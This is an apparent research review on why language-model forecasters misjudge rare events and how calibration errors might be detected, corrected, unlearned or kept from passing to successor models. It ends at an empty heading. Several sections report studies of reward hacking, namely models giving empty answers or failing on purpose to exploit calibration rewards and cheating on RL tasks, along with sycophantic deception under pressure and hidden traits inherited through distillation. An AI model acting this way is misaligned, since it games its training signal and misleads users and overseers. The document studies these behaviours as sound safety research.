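The probes are little help in checking forecasts of rare events. They estimate whether an answer is right, not how likely a supplier is to fail, and the ten equal bins used for the Eternis model would group probabilities of 1% and 5% together. A probe for supplier failures would need its own training data containing many failures. A company with such data could use it to correct the written forecasts directly.

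Probes may be more useful for finding influences that a model doesn't mention. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than 5 points, but in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Some of these shifts may be noise, since each forecast was an average of only three answers. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of those 107 cases. An agent's notes from an older model could also influence a new model without being mentioned, so reading the new model's reasoning isn't enough to rule this out.

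### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some errors can be found without knowing any outcomes, because the forecasts contradict each other. In one example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The second event can't happen without the first, so it can't be more likely.

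Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into scores based on how much someone betting against the forecasts could be sure of winning. For an event with a stated probability of *a*, and a probability of *b* that it won't happen, the score is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

This is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. The researchers counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which causes trouble for small probabilities:

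| Chance it happens | Chance it doesn't | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | fails |
| 1% | 95% | 0.016 | fails |
| 1% | 99.9% | 0.005 | passes |
| 1% | 99% | 0 | passes |

In the third row, the model passes even though its two answers contradict each other, implying chances of 1% and 0.1%. The supplier model, in the last row, makes perfectly consistent forecasts that are too low by a factor of five.

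In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models on predicting a stock's price movement the next day. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. One model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. Buying the separate bets and selling the combined one guarantees a profit of 3.34 cents on three one-dollar bets, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

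More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a system can pass all of the paper's tests by always giving a probability of 1/3 to each of three options being true and 2/3 to each being false. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent and found no reliable improvement in accuracy.

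The stock test also barely covered rare events, because its outer ranges began one standard deviation from zero and so included a good share of ordinary days. The profit depends on the absolute gap between probabilities, so the contradiction between 1% and 0.1% earns only 0.45 cents per dollar, the same as giving 50% to heads and 50.9% to tails.

Better tail questions would ask for the same quantity in different forms. If a model gives each of 1,000 suppliers a 1% chance of failing, its estimate of the average number of failures should be ten, even if the failures depend on one another. If its estimate is 50, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the company learns this without waiting a year. It would also help to ask for the probability of losing at least a given amount, since that probability should never rise as the amount increases. These checks would not catch a model that gives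 the same wrong rate in every form.

The prompt also affects how much a model contradicts itself. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions nearly disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events at once, and grew when the prompt included irrelevant remarks such as a gut feeling of around 70%. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also cites evidence that training models with reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduces contradictions.

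These checks could show whether a child model contradicts itself on the same questions as its parent, though this use is untested. The comparison doesn't use outcomes, so it avoids the flaw in Spiro's correlation. But some questions may lead most models to contradict themselves, so the test would again have to include unrelated models.

### Comparing the internals of parent and child

Researchers can also compare two models' activations without deciding in advance what to look for. A crosscoder does this by describing both models' activations with one list of features, or recurring patterns, and showing how strongly each feature appears in each model. The newer model's share of a feature's total strength is about 0.5 if the feature is equally strong in both models and near 1 if only the newer model has it.

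Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made the method better at detecting small differences between models. They tested it on ten fine-tuned models with implanted traits, such as a false belief about baking cakes. The new version found a relevant feature in all ten, compared with six for an earlier version. To check whether a feature affected behavior, they added it to a model's activations or subtracted it. Adding the cake feature made the original model endorse the false belief. When they compared two identical models, every feature's share was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce false differences.

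The results were weaker when the trait was a preference for cats passed on through lists of numbers. Subtracting the feature stopped the model from naming cats as its favourite animal, but adding it to the original model produced affection for animals in general. None of the ten traits was a miscalibration.

This method is also harder to apply to inherited flaws, because it detects what changed between two models and an inherited flaw stays the same. If a child starts from its parent's weights and keeps its overconfidence, the overconfidence may show up as an ordinary shared feature when the two are compared. It would make more sense to compare the calibrated parent with the miscalibrated one, find the feature that separates them, and then look for it in their children. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures, so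 it might also work for a child that learned only from its parent's text.

If such a feature exists, researchers could add and subtract it to measure how much it changes the child model's forecasts of rare events. They would still need to know how often those events occur to tell which forecast is right.

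## Can confidence be corrected after the fact or by retraining?

A company that knows how often its suppliers fail can adjust the forecasts a model has produced or retrain the model on the real outcomes. Both approaches can greatly improve calibration on ordinary questions. None of the studies below checked forecasts of 1% or less separately, and simple calculations suggest that both approaches can go wrong at those probabilities. Only retraining changes the weights, so a successor built from the old model's weights doesn't inherit a correction made to that model's outputs.

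### Three ways to adjust the outputs

The usual methods all need a calibration set, meaning past forecasts with known outcomes. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on the log-odds of a forecast,

L(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. If *p* is the stated probability and *q* the corrected one, the two methods are

temperature scaling: L(*q*) = L(*p*)/*T*

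Platt scaling: L(*q*) = *a* × L(*p*) + *b*.

A temperature *T* above 1 moves every forecast towards 50%. Platt scaling can also move all forecasts up or down by changing *b*. The tester chooses *T*, or *a* and *b*, to get the best average log score on the calibration set.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular formula. It looks for a function *f* that never decreases and that minimizes

Σ (*f*(*pᵢ*) − *yᵢ*)².

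The resulting *f* is a step function. If events given 30% happened more often than events given 40%, the method merges the two groups into one step and gives both their combined frequency. *f* can therefore correct almost any distortion that keeps forecasts in the right order, but it is also more likely to fit noise, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes.

Temperature scaling became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed how well it worked on image classifiers. It reduced one network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.013, compared with 0.050 for isotonic regression. Temperature scaling never changes which answer has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that it is the only linear rescaling of log-probabilities that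 guarantees this.

Confidence can be corrected with little data. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a tool that estimates whether a language model's answers are right. On subjects the tool hadn't trained on, about 100 labelled answers were enough to cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.271 to 0.050 with Platt scaling and to 0.080 with isotonic regression. But a sample of 100 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-thousand event.

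### What happens to a 1% forecast

Suppose a model is overconfident on common questions, and a tester corrects it with a temperature of 1.5. A forecast of 80% becomes about 72%, and a forecast of 1% becomes about 4.5%. For the suppliers that fail 5% of the time, 4.5% happens to be nearly right, but if the original 1% was correct, the new forecast is more than four times too high.

The calibration set does little to prevent this. Suppose it contains 900 forecasts of 80% for events that happen 72% of the time, and 100 forecasts of 1% for events that happen 1% of the time. The temperature with the best log score is about 1.4, which moves the 80% to 73% and the 1% to 3.6%. The average score improves even though the forecasts of rare events, which were accurate, are now too high. Platt scaling could fit both groups exactly, but it would then lower a 20% forecast to about 16%, even if the right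 figure were 28%.

Some forecasting systems have the opposite problem and are too timid. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Platt scaling improved the forecasts by pushing them towards 0% and 100%, and did better than isotonic regression. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed correction of this kind on newer forecasts, multiplying the log-odds by √3. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A correction that suits one system can thus harm another, and the potential harm is greatest in the tail:

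| Stated forecast | Log-odds divided by 1.5 | Log-odds multiplied by √3 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 92% |
| 20% | 28% | 8% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.035% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.0006% |

Isotonic regression avoids imposing one formula on the whole range, but it has almost no data to fit in the tail. It changes every forecast below the lowest one that came true in the calibration set to exactly 0%. With 100 forecasts of 1% for events that do happen 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that none occurs, and the corrected forecast is then 0%. If one occurs, the corrected forecast is 1%, and if two occur, it is 2%. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) warns that the steps in the fitted curve can only be as fine as the data allow. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) limits the output to between 1% and 99%. This prevents an infinite log score, but the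 chosen limit, not the data, then determines the lowest forecasts.

Temperature scaling can fail in the same way. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the outcome the model rates more likely always occurs in the calibration set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every forecast into 0% or 100%. A set of 100 suppliers with a 1% failure rate would contain no failures 37% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding any correction that makes the model more confident, though this would also prevent correcting an underconfident model.

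A company with few failures on record may do better with a simpler correction. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* includes one called a prior shift, which moves the average forecast to the known base rate:

L(*q*) = L(*p*) − average of L(*p*) + L(base rate).

If the model gives every supplier 1% and the records show a 5% failure rate, the shift changes every forecast to 5%. The company needs only the overall rate, which it may know from years of records from before the model. If the model is more wrong about some suppliers than others, the shift won't correct the difference. To do that, the company could use the version of Platt scaling in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which adds a separate offset for each source of questions. It penalizes large offsets, so a source with little data stays close to the common correction.

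### A correction that a successor doesn't receive

All these methods adjust forecasts after the model has made them. The model still produces 1%, and separate software changes it to 5%. A successor built from the model's weights or trained on its uncorrected forecasts also starts out producing 1%.

Training a successor on the corrected forecasts would pass the correction on, but the company would then have to remove or refit the software that applies it. Suppose a temperature of 1.5 changes the old model's 1% to 4.5%, and the successor learns to give 4.5%. If the company applies the same temperature again, customers will see 11.5%. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment with repeated self-training, a correction fitted to the original model similarly left one of its successors 19 points underconfident.

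### A reward for honest confidence

Retraining can put the correction into the weights. Damani, Puri and colleagues (July 2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with RLCR, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with their repair for distilled models. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states its confidence *q*. With *c* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

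*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On average, for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 and stating 95% earns 0.24.

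The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics problems. They compared RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards:

| Training and test | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, untrained model | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on the same task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
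| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Accuracy barely fell here, though it dropped by about nine points in one of Zhang and colleagues' later tests of the method. Roughly half of the calibration error remained on new tasks. The gain also depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 with right-or-wrong rewards to 0.23 with this method.

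Much of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering confidence overall. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had a Brier score of 0.37, and RLCR scored 0.21. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would score 0.235.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second language model to judge the first one's answers, and it did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets. This shows that a developer can get most of the benefit without changing the original model, but must then run two models. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for a similar comparison in forecasting, with the same data and computing power for both approaches.

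Training needs to reward correctness as well as calibration. When the researchers rewarded only calibration over the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it a perfect Brier score but zero accuracy.

Replacing the squared gap with the log score can create the same temptation. An honest model's average reward is then

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

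which is −0.19 at *p* = 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose unless it has an answer with at least a 65% chance of being right. In a test where the model had to guess the next random draw, training with the log score led it to give an invalid answer almost every time. On HotpotQA this didn't happen, and the log version was only slightly worse than the standard one. None of these tests involved rare events.

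### Training on real events

Forecasts of outside events don't have this loophole, because the model can't choose an event that is sure not to happen. The reward can be the negative Brier score alone. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. With standard GRPO, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. A modified GRPO reduced that share to 7.9%.

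The modification removed one step. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division causes the trouble. Suppose a supplier has a 5% chance of failing, and the model forecasts 5% once and 1% once:

| Outcome | Chance | Better forecast | Advantage in Brier reward | Advantage after dividing |
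|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 95% | 1% | 0.0024 | 2 |
| Fails | 5% | 5% | 0.0776 | 2 |

Without the division, the 5% forecast's rare but large advantage outweighs the 1% forecast's frequent but small one. The division makes both advantages the same size, so the 1% forecast comes out ahead because it wins 19 times out of 20. Training therefore pushes the model towards the error the company wants to remove, even though the Brier score is proper.

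Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, confirmed that this division can cause overconfidence. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO learned to forecast 1%, the lowest value allowed, for every event with a probability below 50%. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Its ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division, while accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%. Half of the outcomes in the gene data were positive, so this experiment didn't test rare events either.

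The 7.9% figure doesn't prove good calibration, since many questions may deserve a forecast below 10%. Better evidence comes from a model that Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained on about 110,000 questions using a version of the modified method. Its ECE was 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the original model. Its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.192, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market. All the test questions came from Polymarket, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain holds on other tasks.

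### Forecasters trained in 2026

The strongest evidence from 2026 comes from *AlphaBet*, in which Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search old news and forecast the same event on several dates before its outcome was known. The training events closed by February 2026, and the test events ran from March to May. On questions like those in training, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. (This version of the score sums the squared errors over all the options, so it can go as high as 2.) On FutureX, a separate set of forecasting questions, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

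To find out what had improved, the researchers gave the original and trained models the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better, while the articles it found accounted for an improvement of only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from how it turned evidence into probabilities, though this includes both calibration and telling likely events from unlikely ones. Restoring GRPO's division step again made calibration worse and left accuracy about the same.

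Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026) describes another large gain. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Its score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. (Always answering 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100.) But the tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025 and the training questions ran to December 2025, so the model may have learned something about the test outcomes during training. In *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains on live questions as their outcomes arrive, accuracy generally improved over eight days.

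Evidence that the gains carry over to other tasks is mixed. *OpenForecaster*, a post, reports that a model trained on about 50,000 questions drawn from news also became better calibrated on general knowledge and science exams. Its long-term forecasts contradicted each other less overall, but on one measure, contradictions between the probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening grew by 46%. When Ye and colleagues applied the same training recipe to GLM-4.5-Air and had it search for its own evidence, its score improved on FutureX. On their main test, its score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 (lower is better), but that difference could be due to chance.

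### Why rare events teach the model so little

Removing the division step leaves a weaker form of the same problem. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.0001 higher under the Brier reward than a forecast of 1% when the event doesn't happen, and 0.018 lower when it does. On average, the 1% forecast scores only slightly higher, as the earlier comparison of scoring rules showed. In a batch of 64 questions about such events, there is a 53% chance that none of the events happens, and the whole batch then pushes the model toward forecasts that are too low.

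Brier rewards can also discourage a model from attempting hard questions that have no fixed list of answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the paper behind OpenForecaster, explains that a correct answer barely changes the reward when the model has low confidence in it. Adding a reward for accuracy worked better, and the model then answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

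A log reward gives the rare event much more weight. In the example with forecasts of 0.1% and 1%, the correct forecast of 1% scores 2.3 higher than the other when the event happens and 0.009 lower when it doesn't. But a single surprise can dominate a batch, and Mantic found training more stable with the Brier reward. A floor of 0.1% on forecasts prevents infinite penalties, but the model then earns the same reward whether it forecasts a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million. Ye and colleagues note that a log score with such a floor is no longer strictly proper.

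*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) compared five rewards on gpt-oss-120b, using 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions. One of the rewards, Beta(2,8), is a proper score designed to emphasize low probabilities.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Log, with a floor of 0.1% | 0.165 | 0.043 |
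| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |

The differences between the three rewards are small, and the main comparison used only one training run per reward. About 28% of the test events happened, so the results provide little evidence about very unlikely events. Beta(2,8) may not help with those events, because it weights errors in proportion to *q*(1 − *q*)⁷. This weight peaks at 12.5% and is lower than the Brier score's weight below about 1.6%.

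Bereket and Leskovec mention that, where true frequencies are available, a developer could reward the model for matching them instead of a single outcome. Each example would then push a 1% forecast towards the true 5%, whether or not that supplier failed. This requires reliable frequencies for groups of similar suppliers, and it makes it harder for the model to learn which suppliers within a group are riskier.

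The company could also train on a higher share of failures than occurs naturally. If 50 of its 1,000 suppliers failed, it could keep all 50 and a random 50 of the 950 survivors. The model would then learn that half of all suppliers fail. To correct the forecasts, the company would have to divide the odds in each one by 19, which turns 50% back into 5%. This changes only the outputs, so a successor trained on the raw forecasts would still learn the 50% rate.

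## Can unlearning remove a bias, and does the removal last?

Unlearning can make an unwanted behaviour much rarer, but a few steps of further training often bring it back. Distilling the treated model into fresh weights makes the removal harder to undo, but can take nearly as much compute as training a new model. Neither method fixes a wrong probability unless the developer knows the right one. Only the experiments below on steering a model's stated confidence measured calibration. Most of the others tested the removal of lies, memorized text or skills, so they are evidence about miscalibration only by analogy.

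### What counts as unlearning

Suppose a company trained a model on a dataset and now wants to remove the influence of one part of it, *F*. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as producing a model that could equally well have come from training from scratch on everything except *F*. Because training involves chance, the definition compares distributions of possible models. The obvious way to meet it is to retrain, which is usually too expensive for a large model. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference:

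distance(unlearned models, models retrained without *F*) ≤ *τ*.

The distance between unlearned and retrained models can be measured by their weights or their behaviour. One common version limits the factor by which the probability of any result can differ between the two. If the limit is a factor of 1.1 and 40% of retrained models would give a forecast below 2%, then between about 36% and 44% of unlearned models must do so.

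For the company with the supplier forecasts, *F* could be the old model's answers. Exact unlearning would remove a 1% forecast if the successor learned it only from those answers, but not if the remaining data also supports it.

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for this kind of deletion. Most of the work below uses it more loosely to mean making a model stop doing something, which is easier. For example, a model that refuses to discuss suppliers has stopped giving the 1% forecast, but a retrained model would still make forecasts.

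### Four ways to change the weights

The most direct method, gradient ascent, raises the model's loss on chosen examples, where ordinary training would lower it. To protect everything else, developers often add ordinary training on examples worth keeping, so that the model minimizes

−(loss on unwanted examples) + (loss on examples to keep).

The loss on an unwanted example has no upper limit, so training can keep pushing until it damages the whole model.

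Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces the push as the unwanted answer becomes rarer. Let *r* be the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. The penalty is

−(2/*β*) × ln *σ*(−*βr*), with *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

and the resulting push is 2*σ*(*βr*) times as strong as under gradient ascent. With *β* = 1, the two are equally strong at the start. Once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, NPO's push has fallen to 18% of gradient ascent's, and once it is a hundredth as likely, to 2%.

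Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's activations towards a random direction on unwanted examples and keeps them close to their original values on other examples. This makes the model unreliable on the unwanted subject.

A developer can also train a copy of the model to show the unwanted behaviour, measure how the weights changed, and subtract some multiple of that change from the original:

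new weights = old weights − *λ* × (copy's weights − old weights).

The company could train a copy of the model to state failure rates at a fifth of their true values, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model to try to raise its forecasts. This might also raise forecasts that were already correct.

These methods all require the developer to know what to remove. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to find a trait that a student inherited through unrelated training data when they don't know what the trait is. The teacher writes several datasets, each on a different task. The researchers then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and compare the weight changes. A hidden trait should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the changes from learning each task's skills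 should vary. The method therefore favours directions in which the average weight change is large relative to its variance.

For example, suppose a trait direction has an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01, and a skill direction has an average of 5 and a variance of 10. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.5 for the skill. In Qwen2.5-7B students that had picked up a preference for an animal, subtracting the direction found this way suppressed the preference and barely affected performance on the tasks.

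The method always returns some direction, but that direction may not correspond to a flaw, so Egan and colleagues suggest amplifying it to see how the model's behaviour changes. The method also assumes that the trait is irrelevant to the tasks. This may not hold for a tendency to understate risk if several of the datasets involve judging risks.

### Why a bias is harder to remove than a fact

To make a model forget someone's address, a developer can collect the documents that contain it. No such set of documents exists for a tendency to underestimate the probability of rare events. That tendency may come from thousands of individually accurate texts, and it is visible only across many forecasts.

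Forgetting a wrong number also doesn't teach the model the right one. Suppose the model usually answers "1%" but sometimes gives another figure. If training eliminates "1%" and the other answers grow in proportion, the result is:

| Forecast | Share of answers before | Share of answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 60% |
| 1% | 90% | 0% |
| 2% | 3% | 30% |
| 5% | 1% | 10% |

The average forecast barely moves, from 1.01% to 1.10%, and most answers are now 0%, which is worse. The company could instead train the model to answer "5%", but that is the retraining described in the previous section, and it requires knowing the true rate.

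Unlearning is better suited to narrower problems, such as a tainted dataset the company can identify (a batch of old forecasts, for example) or a specific false rule the model learned in training, like "suppliers of this type almost never fail". It could also help with a bias like anchoring, where the model already gives a better answer when the irrelevant number is absent. Even then, removing one bias may leave or worsen others. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) argues that general unlearning methods can't reduce many social biases at once while preserving a model's abilities.

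### Lies that depend on the prompt

The closest precedent for unlearning an anchoring effect is a study of deception. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, mostly used questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly. They then added an instruction to please the user, had the user state a wrong belief, and kept the cases in which the model endorsed it. Since the model could already give the correct answer, the aim was to stop it from giving a false one under pressure to agree.

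They compared several methods on two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. NPO made the false answers less likely. Counterfactual distillation trained the model to give the same reasoning and answer under pressure as it had given without pressure. Their own method, PACT, used the same honest answers but added a sentence to the reasoning that acknowledged the pressure and declined to follow it. PACT also trained on harmless uses of instructions, such as keeping a secret.

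| Model and method | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, out of 30 | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, untreated | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% |
| R1-Distill, NPO | 25.0% | 25 | 82.6% |
| R1-Distill, counterfactual distillation | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% |
| R1-Distill, PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% |
| QwQ, untreated | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% |
| QwQ, NPO | 2.5% | 18 | 96.6% |
| QwQ, counterfactual distillation | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% |
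| QwQ, PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% |

Counterfactual distillation removed nearly all the lies, but the model also began to ignore harmless instructions. Its scores on standard mathematics and knowledge tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. NPO's low rate on QwQ overstates its success, because most of the remaining flagged answers kept the flattering tone and dropped only the false claim. Each figure comes from a single training run.

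PACT also had a side effect, making QwQ less likely to accept correct suggestions. On questions it couldn't answer unaided, QwQ agreed with a user's correct suggestion 82% of the time before treatment and 30% after. A model should ignore an irrelevant numerical anchor, but a user's suggestion can be evidence, and a forecaster that ignores evidence becomes less accurate.

The same approach could work for anchoring, with the model's answer to the question without the anchor as the target. It wouldn't work for the supplier forecasts, because the model gives 1% with or without pressure and so has no better answer of its own to use as a target.

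### Steering overconfidence

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used it directly on miscalibration. Two models with about 3 billion parameters each answered factual questions and then stated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers identified ten components in each model that contributed heavily to high confidence in wrong answers.

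To find the direction to remove, they took cases in which a model was confidently wrong and replaced its answer with the right one. They kept the cases in which its stated confidence then fell sharply, and averaged the difference in activations:

*v* = average of (activations after the wrong answer − activations after the right answer).

While the model stated its confidence, they subtracted *α* × *v* from the activations of those ten components. These are some of the results on PopQA, a set of trivia questions:

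| Model | Strength (*α*) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

This is a large improvement, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen improved similarly. The gains were smaller on the MMLU exam, where ECE fell by about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

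Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved Llama's ECE but worsened its Brier score, which suggests that stronger steering removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. A model that is right a fifth of the time and always states 20% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, almost exactly Llama's Brier score at strength 0.6, yet its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

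The direction separates answers by stated confidence rather than correctness. In the cases used to define it, the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that adding or subtracting such a direction raised or lowered stated confidence roughly linearly.

Subtracting the direction could make forecasts of rare events worse. It makes a model state lower numbers, but the supplier forecasts are already too low. If the same direction affects forecasts, subtracting it could push a forecast of 1% towards 0%. A developer would need to find and test a separate direction for underestimating rare events.

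### Side effects of steering cognitive biases

Steering has worked less cleanly on cognitive biases. In their CogBias study, Huang and colleagues compared activations under prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with those under prompts that warned against it. Subtracting the difference reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost less than one point on average across 25 other tests. But the similarly sized Qwen model lost 19 points when the researchers steered against judgment biases, which include anchoring.

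In control experiments, random directions also reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than removing a specific bias. For judgment biases, warning the models about the shortcuts wasn't a good alternative because it slightly reduced accuracy.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models against belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments because their conclusions are believable. On a measure that combines accuracy with a penalty for bias, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 95.0 in English with steering and 98.6 with fine-tuning. Steering also made models much worse at questions that required factual knowledge, apparently because it suppressed the meaning of the text along with the bias.

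Like recalibration, steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a successor could learn the correction only from text the old model wrote while the developer was steering it.

### Keeping a trait out during training

It may be easier to stop a successor from acquiring a flaw than to remove it later. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, one tool for doing this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a character trait and when it doesn't. An automated procedure can build one from a written description of the trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made persona vectors reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear,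 about as well as purpose-built ones.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors during training. They added the unwanted trait's vector while the model learned from flawed data, then removed it when training ended. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the weights didn't have to change as much towards it to fit the data.

Inoculation prompting does something similar with a written instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out at test time, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. Instructions unrelated to the trait didn't have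 this effect.

The method also prevented models trained on insecure code from becoming broadly malicious, and early results suggested that it could block traits hidden in unrelated data. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models under reinforcement learning cheated on nearly every training task when the researchers added a sentence inviting them to cheat, but almost never after the researchers removed it. Africa and Holmes note in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

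Inoculation hides a trait more than it removes it. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring out the malicious behaviour. In Africa and Holmes's main tests, models treated with an earlier version of the method gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when prompted with the inoculation instruction. Replacing the instruction with an invented token that users can't type reduced this to 8% or less. But the token did little against sycophancy. With it, Qwen endorsed a user's wrong answer 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% without inoculation and 17.7% with the ordinary English instruction.

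A company that has to train on its old model's reports could add an instruction to each one, such as "You greatly underestimate how often suppliers fail." If this worked, the successor would learn the format of the reports without learning the 1% estimate. It would then keep whatever estimate it had before, which might also be wrong. The experiment would be cheap, and the company could check the result against its failure records.

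### How quickly the behaviour returns

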